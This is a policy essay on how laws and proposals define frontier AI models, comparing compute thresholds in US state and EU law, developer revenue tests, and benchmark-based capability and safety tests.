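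There is already some evidence that a model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, while its small reasoning model o4-mini scores 2.47 at the "high" reasoning setting. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and thinks that o4-mini probably took less than 10^25, the EU's threshold. If so, o4-mini outscored a model trained with more than six times the threshold. Both compute figures are estimates, and a scale that reduces ability to one number may favour models that are good at mathematics and coding. But the gap in scores is large, more than a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

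Lawmakers cannot simply add inference compute to the training total. A model with 405 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token it writes, so even ten million tokens of reasoning on one problem would take only 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute. The sum over all users would be much larger, but it would measure the model's popularity rather than its capability. A threshold for each task would depend on how customers used the model, which the developer could not know before training.

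*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a second, lower one. The lower threshold would need an extra condition, such as heavy use of reinforcement learning, to serve a purpose of its own. Erben and colleagues would leave out inference compute, arguing that customers adopt the techniques that use it after the developer has finished the model. This is true when someone asks a model the same question a hundred times and keeps the best answer, but it is less convincing for o3, which OpenAI itself trained to reason at length.

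*Beyond Training* (2026) states that no existing compute-threshold regime attaches any duty to inference. It still describes training thresholds as useful for finding models that may be highly capable, but not for governing what happens to a model after training.

### Hooker's criticism and the replies

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made many of these objections in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), before reasoning models were on the market. She concluded that the thresholds then in force were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

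Much of the case against a compute threshold rests on small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% between 2022 and 2024. Hooker credits better data and training methods, along with techniques that add little or nothing to training compute, such as letting a model search for information.

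These comparisons are less damaging to a compute threshold than they look, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as one with 180 billion parameters trained on 670 billion tokens. Many of the small models were also newer than the large ones they beat. The comparisons show that the same amount of compute does not indicate the same capability over time, which is a serious problem for a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger, but they do not show that a small model can match the best large model of the same year.

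Transformer's GPT-4-era opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler similarly expected improvements after pre-training to benefit all models without letting smaller ones skip several generations. Both arguments were reasonable in 2024, but the o4-mini result weakens them because developers do not apply the same improvements to every model at the same time.

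Hooker also objects that no government has justified its number. The American figure had some rationale, since it exceeded the training compute of every known model, but nobody had shown that danger begins there. The same executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it sixfold, and Hooker saw no clear sign that it was riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that compute thresholds make sense for specialised biology tools, which need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models and depend more on data quality.

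A single compute threshold can also be unfair when applied to different general-purpose models. Supporting each additional language takes more compute, so a threshold may penalise a developer for serving more people. Two models trained with the same amount of compute also count as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

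Erben and colleagues answer these objections one by one and accept several of them. They agree that governments should explain their figures and revise them, and they propose their counting rules to fix vague definitions of FLOP. Regarding small models, they mainly reply that the EU can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, so the threshold does not have to cover every case.

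The strength of that reply depends on which mistake one worries about. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary testing, which can then show that the model is safe. If a dangerous model is below it, the developer has no duty to notify anyone, and officials have to discover the danger themselves before they can designate the model.

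## How laws define frontier models and frontier developers

Most laws that define frontier models use a compute threshold despite its weaknesses, and nearly all the American ones set it at 10^26 operations. Two laws with the same threshold can still cover different models, because the threshold may be a necessary condition, which excludes every model below it, or a sufficient one, which includes every model above it. The EU's threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut with evidence about its model.

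The table applies this scheme to seven definitions. California enacted SB 53 after its governor vetoed SB 1047. The RAISE Act is New York's law, SB 315 is Illinois's, and the FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress.

| Text and status | Figure (operations) | Compute counted | Other conditions | Role of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim test (revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Not specified | None | Necessary and sufficient |
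| SB 1047, May 2024 version (later amended) | 10^26 | Not specified | *Or* expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024 | Sufficient, not necessary |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Original training, with a separate figure for fine-tuning | *And* training cost over $100 million | Necessary, not sufficient |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 | All training, cumulatively | General-purpose model | Sufficient unless rebutted, not necessary |
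| RAISE Act, first version (replaced March 2026) | 10^26 | Not specified | *And* compute cost over $100 million, *or* distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Neither necessary nor sufficient |
| SB 53 (in force), amended RAISE Act and SB 315 (both from January 2027) | 10^26 | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Foundation model | Necessary, and sufficient for foundation models |
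| FRONTIER Act (proposed July 2026) | 10^26 | Nearly the same as in the state laws | Foundation model | Necessary, and sufficient for foundation models |

### The order that set the figure

Executive Order 14110 described dual-use foundation models by the dangerous things they could do, but separate technical conditions determined which companies had to report to the government. President Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to set these conditions and update them regularly (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary did so, the two compute figures applied.

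The description and the figures could cover different models. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations that could help novices make chemical weapons would have fitted the description, but its developer would have had nothing to report. The developer of a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to report even though the model did not fit the description. The description was better in one respect, because it covered a dangerous model even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

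The order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, if its machines shared one data centre and a fast network. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Officials would therefore have known who could train a covered model, even if a developer failed to report one.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. State legislators kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the lower one for biology models. Their laws cover only foundation models, so they exclude a specialised biology model however much compute its training used. A newer federal order, Executive Order 14409, uses classified tests of hacking ability to select models, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports.

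### California swaps "or" for "and"

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 had a second test besides its compute threshold. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the drafters added this test to future-proof the bill. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the test would by 2027 have covered models trained with only about 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

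The test was clever because developers could apply it before training, by forecasting a planned model's scores from its compute. But they would also have had to estimate the benchmark scores of a model trained with 10^26 operations for comparison, and as far as anyone outside the leading companies knew, no such model existed. The first model known to have passed 10^26 came out in February 2025.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics expected many models to pass 10^26 soon and feared that the performance test would come to cover smaller models too. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replaced the test with a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. This requirement could only remove models from the category, whereas the performance test had added them. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the replacement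 a big change that severely weakened the bill.

How many it would have removed depends on the price of compute. If p is the market price of one operation in dollars, a newly trained model counted only if its training compute exceeded

max(10^26, 100,000,000 / p)

The Institute for Law & AI's paper estimated that a 10^26 run already cost more than $100 million in 2024, so the condition changed nothing at first. Heim and Koessler put the cost that year at about $70 million. At their price, the effective threshold would have been about 1.4 × 10^26 from the start, and it would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26 if the price of compute had then halved. The condition therefore tied the threshold to the price of compute rather than to what models could do. The developer also assessed the cost itself, and two careful estimates from the same year fell on opposite sides of $100 million.

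Under the final bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a good argument against making a compute threshold a necessary condition for regulation, and it applies equally to SB 53, which California enacted a year later with the same threshold and no alternative test. The legislature acknowledged in its own findings,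 printed in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### New York's distillation clause

In the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, New York's legislature tried to cover at least one kind of small model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost of over $5 million. The cost threshold for distilled models was thus a twentieth of the main one. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations and $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26.

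The clause on distilled models had a limited effect because all the law's duties fell on "large developers", meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small company that distilled a rival's best model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but, if that was its only one, would have had no duties under the law. In practice, the clause covered the smaller models that the biggest developers distilled from their own flagships. It did not cover a model distilled from a distilled model.

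Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would place broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the cost condition and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A small model that a large developer distils from its flagship with 2 × 10^25 operations of training is now not a frontier model in New York, however much of the flagship's ability it keeps.

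The legislature lightened the law's duties as well as narrowing its coverage. The first version prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such ban and consists mostly of duties to publish and report. Heim and Koessler would presumably approve of pairing the law's threshold with light duties, since they think a crude threshold should trigger nothing heavier. But wide coverage is most useful in a disclosure law, because disclosure places little burden on the developer of a harmless model.

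### The definition that three states share

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law to follow the same template, with an independent audit as its main addition. All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

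They also state which compute counts toward the threshold, which SB 1047 and the executive order did not. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore passes the threshold, although neither stage would alone. The laws do not mention the compute a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, whereas the preamble to the EU's law includes synthetic data generation.

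These definitions leave a gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its parameters, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, which passes the threshold, so it is a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has used that much. On the most natural reading, the model has no frontier developer, so nobody owes any duties for it. A prosecutor could argue that the second company used the first one's compute by building on its model, and the text does not rule this out. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures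 Act* that left the state senate omits the phrase about what the person has used, which makes the prosecutor's reading easier to defend.

Buying the parameters of a frontier model outright does not make a company a frontier developer, because the company did not train the model. The first version of New York's law addressed this by passing the seller's duties to a buyer who took over all the rights in the model. The amended definitions contain no such rule.

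The drafting is better on timing, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run it intends to take past the threshold. The definition can therefore apply before the model exists.

The threshold no longer covers only models larger than any before them. Epoch AI's middle projection is that about 30 notable models will exceed it by the time New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The states responded by dividing developers into two groups. Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year, describes the aim as covering "well-resourced" developers.

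A large frontier developer in California must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Other frontier developers must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report with each new model. That report must list the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, but it doesn't have to include any safety test results.

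### Europe lets both sides correct the figure

Under the EU AI Act, a developer can rebut the presumption that applies above 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the Commission then has seven criteria to consider, including the model's number of parameters, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The number of users is a weak indicator of what a model can do, but some harms grow with it.

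Three cases show how this differs from the American approach. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California. An unimpressive model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is covered in both places, but its developer can argue that it should not be only in Europe. A highly capable model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations falls below both thresholds. The Commission could still designate it, but no official in the three states could. California only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

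The European approach leaves more room to correct mistakes, but it is less predictable. An American developer can determine whether its model is covered with one calculation, while a European developer whose model falls below the threshold may still see it designated later. That uncertainty seems worth accepting where the duties are mainly to test and report, but it would be harder to defend if designation took a model off the market.

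### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would replace the state approach with a national one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

The bill's definition of a frontier model is close to California's, but its wording is flawed. The draft circulated as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated the day before its introduction, gives the threshold as "10✖26", which is literally 260 operations. The sponsors clearly meant 10^26, the figure in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The draft also counts compute used for any "substantial modification", which it defines as a change in how a developer deploys the model, such as releasing its parameters,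 even though releasing parameters takes no training compute.

More original is the way the bill sorts developers, which combines revenue with spending on AI over the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer has revenue of more than $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue of more than $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

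Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, and report serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers would need continuous assessment by an independent organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them.

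Spending and revenue pick out different companies. The four in this table are invented, and each has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Research start-up: no revenue, $5 billion spent on AI in three years | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Young AI company: $200 million revenue last year, $2 billion spent on AI in three years | Frontier developer | Large |
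| Retail chain: $30 billion revenue last year, $400 million spent on AI in three years | Large | Frontier developer |
| Leading AI company: $20 billion revenue last year, $60 billion spent on AI in three years | Large | Very large |

Spending on AI development is a better measure than revenue. The retail chain's revenue comes from groceries and is no evidence that its model is unusually capable. But revenue is easier to check, because it is a single line in a company's accounts. Measuring spending requires deciding which salaries, chips and buildings count as AI development, and a company just below $1 billion would have good reason to classify its costs in ways that keep it under the threshold.

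The start-up is a worse problem, because it may have one of the strongest models in the world. It stays in the lowest group under both approaches because it sells nothing. The federal bill could fix this by making the spending test sufficient on its own. A company that can spend $5 billion on AI can afford an audit, though the sponsors may have wanted to protect companies that cannot yet pay for compliance.

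Both approaches also count affiliates, so a rich parent company can't avoid the definition by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with no revenue. California's definition of an affiliate depends on control, so an investor with a large minority stake doesn't count. The federal draft, read literally, includes only companies that control each other through an intermediary. It would therefore exclude a parent that owned its AI laboratory directly, which is presumably another drafting mistake.

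### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Revenue and spending tests come from a more ambitious idea, that the law should regulate the companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out this idea in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under their proposal, a legislature would choose companies by size or spending on AI research, and those companies' duties would cover everything they build.

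One reason to apply duties to developers rather than to individual models is that a company usually carries them out in the same way for many models. These duties include protecting parameters from theft, deciding which employees may use an unreleased model and responding to incidents. A company also changes more slowly than its products. It may release a dozen variants of a model in a year, and somebody has to work out the status of each one under a model-based rule, whereas the company's status is already settled under a developer-based rule.

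The existing laws adopt this idea only in part. They select companies by compute first and then sort them by size, so a large company that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties. Even a large frontier developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. OpenAI's o4-mini is not a frontier model under any of the state laws if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right, although it outscored the much larger GPT-4.5. A law that regulated OpenAI as a company would cover o4-mini, as well as unreleased and distilled models, without anyone having to count operations. The distillation clause that New York dropped would then be unnecessary for the largest developers.

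Laws that cover only large developers could miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at $70 million, which a start-up with rich investors could easily afford. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching that model three years later would cost about $2.6 million, even if compute got no cheaper. A company of that size would be far below any revenue or spending threshold that legislators have proposed, and its model would by then be below the compute threshold too.

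How serious this objection is depends on which dangers the law is meant to address. The biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first, so a law meant to find unfamiliar dangers loses little by concentrating on them. The exceptions are specialised tools like AlphaFold, which took little compute, and any breakthrough in training methods at a small laboratory. The objection is much stronger for abilities already known to be dangerous, because small firms can reproduce those within a few years and a developer-based law would never apply to them. Changing the size threshold does not help, because a threshold low enough to include a firm that spends $2.6 million on a training run would also include thousands of companies whose models could not hurt anyone. Only testing the models could distinguish the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

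## Definitions based on measured capability

A capability test measures what a model can do instead of the resources used to train it. It can include a small model distilled from a flagship model and exclude a huge one that performs poorly. Capability is also more directly related to danger, because a model that can't write a working cyberattack won't help anyone carry one out, however much compute its developer used.

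Defining frontier AI by measured capability has considerable drawbacks. A developer can't tell whether its model qualifies until after training it. The score depends on how the tester runs the test, including how long the model may reason and which tools it can use. A company that dislikes its score can dispute the questions, the marking and the setup.

The EU has to face these problems because its law treats training compute only as grounds for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but does not name any. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a method for the Joint Research Centre in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, but the European Commission does not have to use it.

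### Choosing the tests

The first step is to choose the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that researchers widely accept, and suggest 100 citations as a rough sign of acceptance. Each test should measure general ability or add a skill that the others miss. A developer should be able to download it and run it for about $1,000 or less, with no more than three days of one person's work. The best models' scores must also not be so close to the maximum that they no longer show which model is more capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

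They propose six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro: exam questions with ten possible answers each.
- GPQA-diamond: science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- MATH level 5: the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval: short programming exercises.
- SWE-bench Verified: software engineering tasks for AI agents, cut from 500 to 50 to save money.
- MLE-bench: machine-learning engineering tasks, also in a shortened version.

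### Turning many scores into one

Ruan and colleagues found that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. One number can therefore represent much of what the tests measure, and principal component analysis is a standard way to find it. With two tests, each model can be drawn as a dot on a chart, with its score on one test along the bottom and its score on the other up the side. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the other, the dots form a long cloud that slopes upwards. The analysis finds the line through the cloud along which the dots are most spread out, and a model's position along that line is its combined score. The same method works with four tests, though the chart would need four dimensions.

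Here are five invented models and two invented tests.

| Model | Science | Coding | Science, standardised | Coding, standardised | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapok | 45 | 74 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.12 |
| Larch | 55 | 78 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| Maple | 60 | 86 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Nutmeg | 65 | 80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Oak | 75 | 82 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

Standardising puts the tests on the same scale. The science scores average 60, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10. The coding scores average 80, with a standard deviation of 4. Maple's coding score of 86 becomes (86 − 80)/4 = 1.5.

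When two standardised tests rise and fall together, the line always slopes at 45 degrees, which gives them equal weights of 1/√2, or about 0.71:

combined score = 0.71 × (science − 60)/10 + 0.71 × (coding − 80)/4

With three or more tests, the weights can differ, and a test that correlates more strongly with the others gets a larger weight. In this example, the combined score captures 82.5% of the variation between models. The rest comes from differences in the models' relative strengths, such as Maple being much better at coding than at science.

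One extra point in coding raises the combined score 2.5 times as much as one extra point in science. This is because the five models' coding scores are closer together, so one point is a larger share of the spread between them. The difference doesn't reflect a judgment that coding is more important.

Finally, the authority picks a reference model that it considers just good enough to count as frontier. If it picks Nutmeg, the threshold is 0.35, and Maple, Nutmeg and Oak all qualify. If it picks Maple, the threshold is 1.06, and only Maple and Oak qualify.

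### What the method does with real models

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models, using the first four of their benchmarks. The weights were 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. A model's combined score is the weighted sum of its four results, written as fractions (73.5% becomes 0.735), minus 5.25.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which set the threshold at 0.99. Nine models from five companies reached it. The table lists seven of the 33 models.

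| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
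| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Two of these results conflict with the EU's compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold but scores well below GPT-4o, while Qwen2.5 72B is below it but scores above GPT-4o. Meta could use a result like the first to argue against the presumption, and the Commission could use one like the second to justify designating Qwen.

The statistics make surprisingly little difference, since a plain average of the four scores puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer an equally weighted alternative because more people would understand it, and a regulator that expects to defend its decisions in court should probably prefer it.

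Mistral Large missed the threshold by 0.05, and scoring 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond would have been enough to reach it. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method's robustness by adding random errors, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, to every score. The ranking of the 33 models hardly changed, with only about nine of the 528 possible pairs swapping places. But a company whose model is near the threshold can't rely on that stability. Errors of that size shift a model's combined score by about 0.13, so with the threshold held at 0.99, Mistral Large would cross it about a third of the time.

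DeepSeek-R1's score is wrong because the model kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer. It finished 31st, behind a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Hobbhahn and colleagues report the fault themselves and present the exercise as a demonstration. Under a real law, though, a company that wanted to avoid the extra duties would benefit from a token limit that was too low.

### Preventing developers from gaming the test

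Hobbhahn and colleagues try to prevent such tricks by specifying how to run each test. On the question-and-answer tests, the model gets no worked examples, reasons step by step and in most cases takes the test three times. For agent tests, they would require a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool. They concede that a developer could hide a model's ability more easily in agent tests, where the software around the model strongly affects the results.

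They would also ban training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and they expect that companies won't want to look incompetent to customers. That second deterrent is fairly weak, because a company could advertise a high score from an elaborate setup and report a lower one from the official setup. A better safeguard is their rule that the regulator's score prevails if it is substantially higher and was obtained by the same method. The EU's AI Office has the power to evaluate models itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 29 August 2026.

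To save money, the proposal starts with one cheap test, MMLU-Pro, and exempts models that score below 65% from further testing. This would have removed 19 of the 33 models. The percentage is illustrative, but a developer could easily evade any such cutoff by keeping that one score low. DeepSeek-R1's faulty score of 49.9% would have exempted it at this stage.

Developers can assess their own models only if they have the test questions, but published questions end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers looks more capable than it is. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority could keep some hidden tests of its own.

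### Fixed or relative, depending on the reference model

The same formula can give a fixed or a relative definition. If the authority names GPT-4o once and never updates that choice, the test is a fixed capability threshold, and ordinary models will pass it within a few years. If the authority keeps replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, the definition is relative. A former leader then stops qualifying as frontier without having changed, as Alder and Birch did in the earlier example.

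Hobbhahn and colleagues intend the second. They chose GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model for February 2025, but by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. The choice of reference model affects which models qualify far more than the weights do. With o1-preview as the reference, the number of qualifying models falls from nine to two, both made by OpenAI.

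Hobbhahn and colleagues would set the line between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest, but the law's circular wording does not settle which models are the most advanced. One practical guide is the number of companies the rules were written for. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI say they assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Using GPT-4o as the reference model gives five providers, the bottom of that range.

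### Composite indices and worn-out benchmarks

Epoch AI has built an index that would make it easier to move the line. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, and a model doesn't have to take all of them. The index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI can place a model that took only an old, easy test on the same scale as one that took only a new, hard test if other models took both, because their results show how much harder the new test is.

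Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a regulator could convert a margin in points into a margin in time. Defining frontier models as those within 14 points of the leader would be roughly equivalent to the Frontier Model Forum's test, which compares a model with those in wide use for at least a year.

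The index is less precise than a legal threshold needs to be. Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3. That range is as wide as four months of progress. Scores may also shift when Epoch AI adds benchmarks, although it plans to keep its two reference points roughly fixed. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and some of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index, but a regulator would probably still want to run its own.

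Any test of this kind has to allow for benchmarks becoming obsolete, which Epoch AI finds usually happens within one to three years. In 2025, for example, Hobbhahn and colleagues called SWE-bench Verified the go-to test for coding agents. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Legislators who had written the benchmark into a law in 2025 would have had to replace it within a year.

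The proposed rule for retiring benchmarks might not have caught this. If a tenth of a test's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%, so even three perfect models would never come within a point of 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the maximum, but someone has to find the errors first. Judging by their own data, the rule also seems to keep benchmarks too long. They suspected that HumanEval could no longer separate the best models, but the rule would have kept it because the top three scores were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%.

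Benchmark saturation is a bigger problem for a relative definition than for a fixed one. A model with perfect marks on all four benchmarks scores 4.90 under the formula, and no future model can score higher. As the leading models approach 4.90, they become impossible to rank, so the authority can't set a threshold between them. A fixed threshold only requires testing whether a model is better than GPT-4o, which the saturated benchmarks can still do.

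Leaked questions are a problem for both because they inflate scores. They could also give developers, who would normally promote their results, a reason to argue that their models had only memorised the answers.

Replacing a benchmark that is no longer useful changes the scale, so the authority has to test the reference model again, and by then its developer may have withdrawn it. Epoch AI's method of linking old tests to new ones avoids much of this problem.

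### Testing for danger directly

A combined score can miss a dangerous skill. The first component in the Hobbhahn data accounts for 69% of the variation between models, and unusual skill at hacking or virology could easily fall in the other 31%, or not be tested at all. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that a model can score below the best models on general benchmarks and still help someone carry out a cyberattack.

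Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the capability proposal, would therefore classify models by both their general ability and their results on safety benchmarks, which check for particular harms. Every model would first take cheap tests for general ability, manipulation and loss of human control. Models above a capability threshold, or intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more expensive tests on weapons and cyberattacks.

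This sequence partly defeats its purpose, because a mediocre chatbot with exceptional knowledge of pathogens would fail the capability screen, show no sign of manipulating anyone, and so never be given the biology test. Screening every model for the few most serious dangers would fix this but cost more.

Safety benchmarks are also less developed than tests of general ability. Vanschoren considers those for cyberattacks fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. In one OpenAI test of manipulation, an AI tries to talk another AI into handing over money, which may reveal little about how well it would persuade a person. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, many of them very narrow.

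Many of these tests count how often a model gives a harmful answer, so they measure how readily it refuses as well as what it can do. On AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models fail more than 10% of the time. A developer could improve that figure by training its model to refuse, and the model would then fall outside the definition while retaining the same knowledge. If the developer had published the model's parameters, users could reverse that training. A legal definition should therefore be based on what a model can do without its safeguards, and the rules on how companies deploy it should cover refusals.

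### Number of users and designation by decision

The EU can also classify a model because many people use it. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, which lists the criteria for designation, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that slants its answers about politics does little harm with a thousand users, but could shift public opinion with a hundred million, even if it is far from the best model available.

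Reach is hard to measure because the law classifies models, while people use products. Few ChatGPT users could name the model that answered them, so a survey would not help. The study would have companies that offer access to a model report every month how many people use it. A company that sells access to an app developer may see only one customer when the app has a million users, so app operators would have to report too.

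Another European law, the Digital Services Act, already uses a threshold of this kind. It puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the act in September 2026, after OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users of its search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The designation applies to the service, regardless of which model runs it.

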